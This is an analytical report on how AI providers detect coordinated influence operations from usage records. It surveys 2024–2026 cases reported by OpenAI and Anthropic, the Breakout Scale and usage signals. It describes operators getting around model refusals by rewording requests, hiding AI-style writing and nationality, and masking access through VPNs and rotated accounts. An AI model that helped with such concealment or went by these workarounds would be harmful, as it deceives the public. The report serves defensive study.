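# Detecting coordinated influence operations from patterns in model API usage

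## What can a model provider see of an influence operation?

An influence operation is an effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, state media, domestic political operators and private firms for hire all run such operations. The material usually appears under invented names, on social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens or on news sites whose reporters do not exist. Operators now use commercial AI models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for much of the writing and related office work. Each request passes through the systems of the provider, the company that serves the model, and normally leaves a record there.

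Public reporting based on such records began on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI, working with Microsoft, described five state-linked hacking groups in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, followed on 30 May and covered five campaigns.

### What sets an influence operation apart

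Providers define influence operations largely by concealment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing the identity or intentions of the people responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a slightly wider definition, which covers efforts to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically" while concealing their origin, sponsorship or coordination. Because concealment is typical but not required, this definition could include a state broadcaster that airs fabrications under its own name.

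Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a related term from social media companies, means several accounts acting together while misrepresenting who runs them. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy for Facebook and Instagram applies the term to sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or look authentic. Meta used to require that the network also aim primarily to manipulate public debate, but it has dropped that condition and enforces the rule regardless of content or ideology. The term therefore only partly overlaps with "influence operation". A large ring of fake accounts promoting a shoe brand could count as coordinated inauthentic behaviour despite having no political aim, and one person with a single fake news site can run an influence operation without a network.

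An influence operation hides who is speaking, and often differs from open advocacy in no other way. A campaign group that asks a model for fifty versions of a letter to parliament and sends them under its own name is taking part in ordinary politics, though a covert operator may use the same arguments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and complained that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. The accounts lied about who was speaking, but many real Americans hold that view, and the news stories linked beside the comments were genuine.

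Advertising is also legitimate when the advertiser is honest about who it is. The advertising version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* forbids advertisers to use false accounts to deceive people about their identity or about the origin, popularity or purpose of their content. One company may produce both advertising and covert political material. OpenAI (2025) reported on a network that did both, and its advertisements were for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling. OpenAI thought this mixture was consistent with a commercial firm for hire. Someone who posts an untrue claim under their own name, perhaps believing it, is not running an influence operation, and Meta has a separate policy for misinformation.

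An influence operation is defined by the people behind it and their purpose, which a provider can seldom determine from a single piece of text. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. To deal with this, OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour across many interactions. How much of a pattern it can find depends on what its records contain.

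### What a usage record contains

A usage record has up to four parts. The prompt is the text, image or file the user submits. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an application's developer places before every conversation, for example to give a chatbot a name, a tone and a list of forbidden subjects. The output is the model's reply. The metadata is information about the request other than its text, such as its time, the network address it came from, the payment method, the age of the account, and the email address or phone number used to register it.

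Metadata can be informative even when the text is unremarkable. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of accounts whose users wrote to the model in Chinese, were active mostly during mainland Chinese business hours and connected through VPNs (services that route traffic through another location). Metadata can also mislead, since operators choose some of it. Anthropic found operators using VPNs, foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and outside services that masked their network addresses to access Claude.

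A provider's records differ depending on how the customer reaches the model. Most published cases involve chat accounts, in which a person types into an app or website. These records tend to follow working hours and include drafts, corrections and stray personal questions. In one scam that OpenAI investigated, workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". An API lets a customer's software send requests to the model, and its records are more uniform. A program may send the same template thousands of times, changing only the topic, with no personal questions mixed in.

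API access also puts a company between the provider and the people who use the model. Suppose a firm sells a writing assistant built on a commercial model. Subscribers register with the firm and pay it, and its servers forward their requests under its own account. The provider receives the text, but the metadata describes the firm. Unless the firm attaches an identifier for each subscriber, the provider sees one business customer with an enormous number of conversations, of which an influence operator's are a small fraction. The text may be missing too, because some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs.

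One scam operation used both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, very likely in Cambodia, that together ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the targets, and automation built on the API handled part of the later conversation. The staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and compile daily reports on each victim. If the gang had used only the API, OpenAI would have had far less evidence of how the business ran.

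### One campaign, stage by stage

A hypothetical campaign shows what a model provider can and cannot see. Two months before an election in a small coastal country, a marketing firm takes money from an undisclosed client to turn voters against a planned port contract.

An employee starts planning the operation by asking a model to summarise the dispute over the port, list the journalists who cover it and draw up a calendar of themes. The provider has these requests in its records, while the social media platform has nothing, because the firm has not yet opened an account there. According to Anthropic, a social media site usually sees an operation once its content is circulating, whereas a provider may see it while people are still building it. But an honest political consultant would make the same requests, so the provider can hold the evidence for weeks before anything marks it as suspicious.

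Next, the employee asks for forty personas, each with a short biography (a dockworker, a nurse, the owner of a fishing boat) and a profile picture. The provider sees one batch from one customer, while the platform sees forty separate registrations, each with its own phone number and device, and must work out that they belong together. Other companies have already seen traces of the operation, since the firm first needed email addresses and an internet connection. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls the AI company's position "intermediate" because it lies between the "upstream" services that supply basic tools and the "downstream" platforms that distribute the finished product.

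A provider sees the most of an operation when the operators use its model to draft content. The employee asks the model for sixty comments in a casual tone, each under 200 characters, with no mention of the client. This request, which readers of the comments never see, often states the deception plainly. The Russian operators in OpenAI's August 2026 case, for example, told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their nationality. But a provider sees only what its own model helps to make. The same operation promoted the website of a supposed institute of experts, and none of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

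After the firm posts the comments, the platform now has better evidence than the model provider. Anthropic says it loses visibility once an operation is live, and OpenAI said in May 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. The provider may have seen some of the preparation. The operators of the data-centre campaign, for example, asked for code that logs in to many accounts at the same time. But the platform can see when each account posts, from what device and through which app. Many of these apps connect through the platform's own API, which is separate from the AI model's API. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) reports that accounts with similar patterns of app use also coordinated in other ways, and that adding app use to the other signs of coordination moderately improved detection in every campaign studied.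 Some evidence at this stage is public. Anthropic noticed one network of fake news sites publishing nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

The firm then amplifies the posts by having its accounts like and answer one another, hoping that a real person with an audience will join in. The provider can see the replies if its model writes them. It cannot see likes, view counts or responses from genuine strangers, but the platform can. If a local radio host reads one of the posts on air, neither company has a record of the broadcast. The provider also cannot estimate a post's audience from the quality of its writing. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI compared posts that one operation had generated in the same batch. Some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, a difference OpenAI attributed mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

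Finally, the employee has to show the client results, so he pastes a list of links and view counts into the chat window and asks for a polished summary. The platform has no access to this document, but it may be the most revealing one the provider sees, since it can set out the operation's purpose, targets and methods together. It can even describe work the model played no part in. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, and OpenAI learned from them that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes Russian operatives who used the chatbot to update their bosses, which provided information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed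 to Russia.

So a provider can again learn about a live operation after the operator posts its content, but only from the operator's own account of it. Operators who report to a paying client or a superior have good reason to exaggerate. OpenAI had a related doubt about the dating scam, where its main evidence of earnings and victim numbers was what the scammers had typed.

To learn what happened after publication, Anthropic relies on open-source research (work that uses only public material), data shared across the industry and published reporting. Pooling data can reveal links that no single company could find. In August 2024, Microsoft exposed websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation. OpenAI then found ChatGPT accounts behind related posts on X and Instagram, and Meta tied the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted users in Scotland, a connection nobody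 had publicly made before.

### Measuring how far an operation spread

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published in 2020. As Nimmo explains in *The Breakout Scale*, it sorts operations by how many platforms and communities the material reached and who repeated it, all of which researchers can observe from the moment of posting. The scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind, which outsiders can rarely determine.

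| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
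| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

If the forty invented personas talk only to each other on one site, the port campaign is in Category One. A report on national radio would move it to Category Four, and a candidate repeating the claim in a debate would move it to Category Five. All of these events happen after publication, so a provider cannot place an operation on the scale from its usage records alone.

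Most of the operations that providers have described rank near the bottom of the scale. None of the five in OpenAI's first influence report was rated above Two. The exceptions are a Russian and an Iranian campaign, which OpenAI described in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* and rated Four and Five. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the first high-impact campaigns that the company had reported.

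The categories do not rank operations purely by audience size. A post that calls for violence belongs in Category Six even if hardly anyone reads it. More seriously, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but fits poorly those that aim to build relationships or gain a place in a community. If one of the forty personas spent two months befriending three officials of the dockworkers' union, the scale would register almost nothing, although those three conversations might affect the port contract more than all the comments together.

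## What have providers reported, and how far can the reports be trusted?

OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic first described a single case, then nine more in September 2026. The two companies decide which cases to publish and hold most of the evidence, so outsiders can check only part of what they report.

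### The record from 2024 to late 2026

The operators described in OpenAI's first influence report, in May 2024, used its models for fairly ordinary tasks. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* describes Spamouflage, a Chinese network of fake accounts whose operators used AI to research the news and fix code for a website aimed at Chinese dissidents. A Russian network used AI to write comments for the messaging app Telegram and debug the program that posted them. OpenAI and Meta both acted against a campaign by Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, whose fake accounts posed as Jewish students, among others. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that none of the operations had relied on AI-generated content alone and that AI did little to solve their main problem, distribution.

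OpenAI published further collections of cases in February, June and October 2025. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) covers accounts, probably Chinese, whose users wrote short comments in English and long articles in Spanish. News sites in Latin America ran the articles, some as sponsored content. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) covers a Russian operation aimed at Africa and the UK that resumed a year after OpenAI first reported it.

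After another collection in February 2026, OpenAI published three reports on particular campaigns. They covered Chinese accounts in the American debate over data centres (10 June), a supposed institute of experts in Israel (25 August) and two "false front" operations (8 October). The table lists the main cases of 2025 and 2026. A dash means that the rating is not listed here.

| Published | Case | Provider | Origin | Target | Main use of the model | Breakout category |
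|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | OpenAI | Probably China | X users, Latin American readers | Comments and articles | — |
| Oct 2025 | Stop News | OpenAI | Russia | Africa, UK | Campaign content | — |
| Feb 2026 | "Cyber special operations" | OpenAI | China | Japan's prime minister, dissidents | Planning (refused), status reports | — |
| Feb 2026 | Fish Food | OpenAI | Russia | Audiences on X and Telegram | Translation, posts, comments | — |
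| Jun 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | OpenAI | Probably China | US, overseas Chinese | Comments, images, work reports | Two |
| Jun 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | OpenAI | Probably China | Audiences in several countries | Comments, cartoons | One |
| Aug 2026 | International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Very likely Russia | Western readers | Promotional posts | Low Three |
| Sep 2026 | Radio Lengo Songo | Anthropic | Russia | Central African Republic | Scripts, contracts, staff scoring | Four |
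| Sep 2026 | LKM Company | Anthropic | France | US, Brazil, France, DR Congo | Articles for fake news sites | Two |
| Sep 2026 | Election platform | Anthropic | Turkey | Malaysia | Software, fake news, dossiers | Two |
| Sep 2026 | Russian state media | Anthropic | Russia | Moldova, Latin America, Africa | News editing | None given |
| Sep 2026 | Iranian state institutions | Anthropic | Iran | Iranians, foreign audiences | Campaign plans, manuals | Three |
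| Sep 2026 | Pro-Awami League fake news | Anthropic | Bangladesh | Rural Bangladeshis | Invented stories in batches | Three |
| Sep 2026 | Exiled Iranian opposition | Anthropic | Staff of opposition media | Iranians at home and abroad | Impersonation, profiling | Two |
| Sep 2026 | Kenyan political posts | Anthropic | Kenya | Kenyans | Posts in batches | One |
| Sep 2026 | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic | United Arab Emirates | UN bodies, European politicians | Dossiers, ghost-written testimony | Three |
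| Oct 2026 | Dark Clark | OpenAI | Russia | Latin America | Internal reports | Five |
| Oct 2026 | Bogus Bylines | OpenAI | Iran | Readers of international news | Articles, pitches to editors | Four (articles), Two (comments) |

### Writing posts

Reports have described operators using models to write social media posts from the start, and the posts often promote something the model did not make. The International Burke Institute's website, registered in February 2025, presents it as an expert community with a street address in Israel. The site lists scholars including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky and publishes a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia.

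OpenAI found that users who were very likely in Russia had asked ChatGPT in Russian to write comments promoting the institute's articles. The comments, mostly in English, appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others came from accounts that appeared to belong to members of the public and posted little else. The operators also replied to real Substack users on various subjects, and typically asked them to follow the institute's channel.

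The same users also worked on material with no obvious tie to the institute. One wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another designed logos for a dozen Telegram channels focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while typical posts promoting the institute drew few views.

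### Running fake newsrooms

An operator running fake news sites needs far more text than one who only comments on the news. In its largest publishing case, Anthropic found one account producing articles for about 70 fake news sites and traced the account to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

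The operators registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites on shared infrastructure. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and based others on real journalists' work. The operators had it slant the same source story in opposite political directions for different audiences, add a political angle to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

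The network's politics varied, so Anthropic concluded that LKM was selling influence to paying clients. It also saw signs of one or more clients with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, though it could not confirm who they were. The article count only weakly supports this, since the 318 articles about Congo are less than 4 percent of the total. The audience figures are more suggestive. In the first weeks, the vast majority of the fake personas following the network's X accounts had ties to Congo, and the Congolese news page was the most shared in the operation.

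The operation in the Central African Republic used a real newsroom, Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts from the capital, Bangui, and has Central African staff. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui gave Claude topics and talking points that praised Russia and attacked France and the local opposition, and had it turn them into scripts, briefings and posts. The user also told Claude to remove stylistic habits that would mark the text as AI-generated. The operators traded airtime for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists, and used that arrangement to get material onto the national broadcaster too.

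The user also used Claude for the station's personnel work. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a scheme for scoring staff members' articles. The user then asked which employees to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring favoured a political line, the user relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and continued. Claude refused to name real people as militants in a text meant to provoke security action against them, so the user used accusations from anonymous sources instead.

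Anthropic linked the user to Politology, once the influence branch of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) reportedly took control of Politology after Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in 2023.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines." The operators used seven fake journalist identities to offer outside publications articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish long drafts and write the emails to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated comments in English and Persian, which attracted little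 attention.

### Building account-management software

Anthropic found an account that had used Claude to build a platform for running fake social media accounts. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold access to the platform, which automated much of the work of running about a thousand fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. The software "warmed up" each account with a period of ordinary-looking activity before use, and regularly renewed the cookies and network addresses that might expose it. Customers could also set how many artificial views a chosen account received, and one request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister.

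Other parts of the platform held census data and millions of voter records. The developers used them to plan messages on race, religion and royalty for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also ran a fake news site, *Malaysia Pulse*, which rewrote genuine Malaysian reporting and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming the source. With Claude's help they compiled dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude identified one of these as material for political defamation, and the user negotiated milder wording.

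Anthropic named no client for the platform. It found that the company had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but saw no evidence that the company won one. The operator's own dashboards showed millions of views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures.

One person can run an influence operation with much simpler software. In a rural district of Bangladesh, a supporter of the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024, wrote a program that used the API to have Claude write fake news. The program generated at least 300 invented stories, and a second program scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead. This is one of the few published cases of an influence operation that relied mainly on API access.

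### Planning and internal reporting

The highest-rated operation in the table, "Dark Clark", made little use of AI to create campaign content. Its operators worked from Russia and targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI saw them use ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most instances, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. The exceptions Antoniuk mentions are fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material circulated online, and at least some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

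Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that Russian operators used the false name Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. "Clark" hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many containing original research, and thought the researchers did not know they were working for Russians.

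The operators reported a more aggressive scheme in Peru. They said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from a false address in the name of the regional education directorate. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, a few of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The articles are public, but the claim that schools complied comes from the operators themselves.

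Internal documents from other operations suggest their scale. The Chinese law-enforcement user in OpenAI's February 2026 report asked for edits to status reports that described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. OpenAI then found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in the status reports, which supports their description of methods more than their figures for staff and accounts. In Iran, people working in or for three state propaganda institutions had Claude write operating manuals, target databases and plans for ministries. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office.

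### Which cases become public

A case becomes public only if the operators used a company's model, the company's investigators noticed, and the company chose to publish. Anthropic presented its nine cases as a selection from the operations it had found. OpenAI often says a case matters because it is new. It described the Burke Institute campaign as previously unreported and more elaborate than other Russian operations it had disrupted. "Dark Clark" was its first Category Five case. Nimmo told reporters that, as far as OpenAI knew, "Sponsored Discontent" was the first Chinese operation anyone had found placing long Spanish articles in Latin America, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

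This makes the reports useful for learning what operators can do, but unreliable for judging what they usually do. A tenth network of fake accounts posting the same short comments adds little to a threat report, even if such networks are by far the most common. The proportion of fake institutes or radio stations in the table is therefore not a sound estimate of their proportion among real operations.

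Location may also affect which operations appear in the reports. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so operators there break the rules just by connecting. Providers have no such reason to look closely at a political consultancy in a country where access is allowed. Anthropic's cases from France, Kenya and Bangladesh show that providers can find such operators, but not how many they miss.

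OpenAI's total of thirty operations in thirty months, an average of one a month, could mean that few influence operations use ChatGPT, that OpenAI catches few of them, or that it publishes only a fraction of those it catches. To tell which, we would need to know how many accounts the company reviewed, how many suspected operations it dropped for lack of evidence, and how many it banned without comment, but the case reports don't include those figures. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* in 2024 against reading too much into OpenAI's first findings. Thirty cases are more informative than those first five, but we still don't know what share of all operations they represent.

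The Breakout ratings are not fully comparable either, because each company rates its own cases. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three after finding matching videos on several channels and platforms, though it saw no sign of a wider audience. It placed the Malaysian platform in Category Two, also for activity on several platforms without a wider audience. The Central African operation's rating of Four is based partly on daily broadcasts by its own station, although local news outlets also carried the material.

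OpenAI concludes from its 30 cases that operations which get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. This is plausible, but it follows partly from how the scale is defined, because any operation that mainstream media amplify is rated Category Four or higher.

### Evidence that only the provider holds

Outsiders often cannot test the most important connection in a report. In "Sponsored Discontent", anyone could read the posts on X and the Spanish articles, but only OpenAI could see that the same accounts had produced both. Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios, that OpenAI could not have made the connection without its records of the accounts' AI use.

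Attributing a campaign to a sponsor often requires readers to trust the provider even more. Anthropic linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. Part of its evidence is a file of standing instructions that listed senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. Such a file would be strong evidence, but readers have only Anthropic's description of it, and a contractor seeking government business might list the same officials. Outsiders can check more of the LKM case because Anthropic published a sample of the domains and a technical identifier that the sites share. They can confirm that the sites belong together, but they cannot see the Claude account that Anthropic connected to the company.

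Prompts can also mislead the provider. The operators of "Dark Clark" claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Earlier investigations had linked both to Politology, and the operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. Lautman reports that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was responsible. Its caution was justified, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. INPACT's *Breached* (2026), based partly on hundreds of leaked documents, reports that Politology also tended to overstate its results to Moscow, but boasting to superiors is too common to show who the operators were.

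OpenAI was equally cautious about two other operations. It thought "Bogus Bylines" was consistent with the work of a commercial firm for hire, but said it could not identify the firm. It also could not link the operators of "Tech and Tariffs" to a particular institution. This caution makes OpenAI's firmer conclusions somewhat more credible, though readers still cannot verify them.

### When the provider has a stake

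The first campaign in OpenAI's June 2026 report, "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI is not neutral on this issue, as Derek Johnson notes in CyberScoop's news article *OpenAI*, because it has sought large sums to build data centres in the United States. He adds that the company did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind American opposition to them. Nimmo told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign that the operation had succeeded.

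The low ratings, One and Two, suggest that OpenAI's interest did not inflate its estimate of the campaigns' reach. That interest may still have influenced what the company chose to publish and how it framed the findings. OpenAI devoted a separate report to two campaigns with almost no audience, and in it called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. A reader could easily associate complaints about electricity bills with China as a result. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that accounts probably run from China joined an argument Americans were already having.

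OpenAI was also a target. From late 2025, a set of X accounts claimed that thieves had obtained their ChatGPT data. OpenAI said the claims were entirely false, though this is a company's statement about its own security. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company linked them to "Tech and Tariffs" through their public behaviour. They repeatedly amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. Independently of OpenAI's assessment, X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the post. This gives some outside support for the view that those accounts were fake, but not for their Chinese origin.

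A provider would face a different conflict of interest if its political allies ran deceptive media, and few people would rely on its own threat team to expose them. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, an April 2026 article in Model Republic, a site critical of the AI industry, makes an allegation of this kind. Its author, Tyler Johnston, describes an AI-generated news site that attacked critics of the industry and sent an interview request in the name of a reporter he could not trace. He argues that a super PAC (an American political committee that can spend without limit) tied to OpenAI appears to fund the site. His evidence is a set of links to a consulting firm that he says is central to OpenAI's political spending, but those links do not prove who paid for the site.

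### The Burke Institute's objection

After the French newspaper *Le Monde* covered OpenAI's findings, the Burke Institute issued a statement rejecting the idea that it was not a legitimate think tank, as Fortune (2026) reports. Fortune's reporters found in their own checks that one author on the site had not known it was using her name until they contacted her, and that two of the listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded.

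In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that the institute listed as affiliates at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works. None of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner, though the website still claimed it was. Brandt observes that no individual signed the institute's statement, which did not address UNICEF's denial.

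These checks confirm that the institute invented some of its credentials, but they are weaker evidence of who runs it. OpenAI's own evidence shows that people very likely in Russia promoted the site but did not use OpenAI's models to write the articles. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but it could not determine how they were related to the people promoting the site.

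Anyone can inspect one clue in the site's text. An article on Germany refers to the "Svetofor coalition", where an English writer would have put "traffic-light coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so the article was probably machine-translated from one of them. This suggests that the author spoke a Slavic language, but it doesn't show that a government was involved.

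The public sources also disagree on some details. Fortune searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October 2025, but the articles OpenAI sampled were dated from September 2025 onward. Perhaps the institute backdated some articles, or the archive missed them. The introduction to Brandt's article says ChatGPT built the institute, including its papers and index. OpenAI had said that its models produced neither the papers nor the index, so anyone who read only that introduction would overestimate what the operators did with AI.

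### Confirmation from outside

Other companies can check a provider's findings against their own records. After OpenAI shared information about the Burke Institute, Meta removed related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Brandt reports that Meta also said the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. Anthropic's investigation in Kenya began with a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender. Both Meta and Anthropic started from OpenAI's information, but each could examine activity that OpenAI could not see.

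A public post that matches a model's output can also support a provider's report. Anthropic found that a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, was identical to text Claude had generated. The public can read the post, but only Anthropic can compare it with the original output. In its report on "Bogus Bylines", OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the false journalists. Bot Mutiny says that NPR, the American public radio network, identified the Middle East Monitor, based in the UK, and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site.

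Daily Kos replied that its staff do not review community posts before publication. Anyone could have posted such an article, so publishing it did not require deceiving an editor. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, nevertheless told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text that legitimate outlets accepted as authentic.

The Central African case has the strongest outside support, because more than one group has investigated the operation. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* reports that documents leaked from Politology show a budget of nearly $100,000 for May 2024, part of it for the radio station. The station dismissed an earlier Forbidden Stories investigation as false. INPACT's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) traces the station's creation and funding to the Wagner Group in 2017. Not all of these findings are independent, because Forbidden Stories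 and INPACT, the group behind the All Eyes on Wagner project, worked from the same leak, and Anthropic took its statement about the station's origins from INPACT.

The link to AI accounts came from separate evidence. INPACT's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices that investigators obtained, from April and May 2026, for basic subscriptions to the two services. The billing address was an apartment building in the tourist district of Madrid, but the email addresses led INPACT to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. INPACT passed the details to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI connected the subscriptions to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. Two months later, Anthropic described the account in Bangui and credited INPACT with the tip that had started its review. The invoices, leaked budgets and the provider's own records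 all pointed to Politology's work in the country.

Politology's security staff also worried about what AI companies could learn. In internal memos from March and May 2026, which INPACT obtained from a second leak, they treated AI tools as a possible source of leaks and told colleagues to remove identifying details from anything they submitted to them.

Each invoice was for little more than €20 a month. OpenAI said the accounts' users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic and done research from public sources. INPACT points out that such tasks would not immediately trigger a provider's safeguards. Both companies acted only after outsiders had found the customer's name.

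## Which patterns in prompts and outputs give an operation away?

A usage signal is any feature of prompts, outputs or metadata that makes it more likely that an influence operation is under way. Signals in the text of requests vary greatly in how much they prove. The users behind Politology's subscriptions mostly had ChatGPT translate and summarise press reviews, a task that embassies and aid agencies also do every morning. Other operators have made requests that are much harder to explain innocently.

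A signal is specific if innocent users rarely produce it. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an influence operation shows the signal divided by the probability that an innocent account does. If 40 percent of operations and 2 percent of innocent accounts ordered comments in bulk, the ratio would be 20, and such an order would make the odds that an account belonged to an operation 20 times higher. OpenAI and Anthropic do not give these percentages in their case reports, so the ranking below, from least to most specific, is a judgement based on the published cases and on who else would have reason to make the same request.

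| Signal | Who else does it | How specific |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for text that does not read like AI writing | Students, copywriters | Very low |
| Prompting in a language that does not fit the claimed identity | Exporters, translators, immigrants | Low |
| Ordering short comments in bulk, in many voices | Marketing agencies | Low to moderate |
| Rewriting one story for opposed audiences | Teachers, debate coaches | Moderate |
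| Hiding the writer's nationality or sponsor | Exiles who fear reprisals | Moderate to high |
| Reusing a file that sets out a covert mission | Novelists, game designers | High |
| Drafting reports or sales pitches about the operation | Journalists working on leaked documents | Very high |

### Comments ordered in bulk

In the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, users who were probably in China often asked ChatGPT for a set number of comments, each with a short character limit and in a colloquial tone. Someone who wants dozens of different comments, all short enough for social media, probably means to post them under more than one name, since a person with a grievance usually writes only one or two.

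OpenAI found that the campaign's most distinctive theme was technological competition between the United States and China. The English comments covered tariffs, rare earths, AI and 5G, and accused Washington of seeking dominance. The users also requested text in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, some of it claiming that America betrays its allies for profit. Large batches of text in Chinese praised China, attacked the United States and Israel, repeated antisemitic tropes and harassed Chinese dissidents. Few private individuals have strong views on all of these subjects, but together they closely match Chinese state interests.

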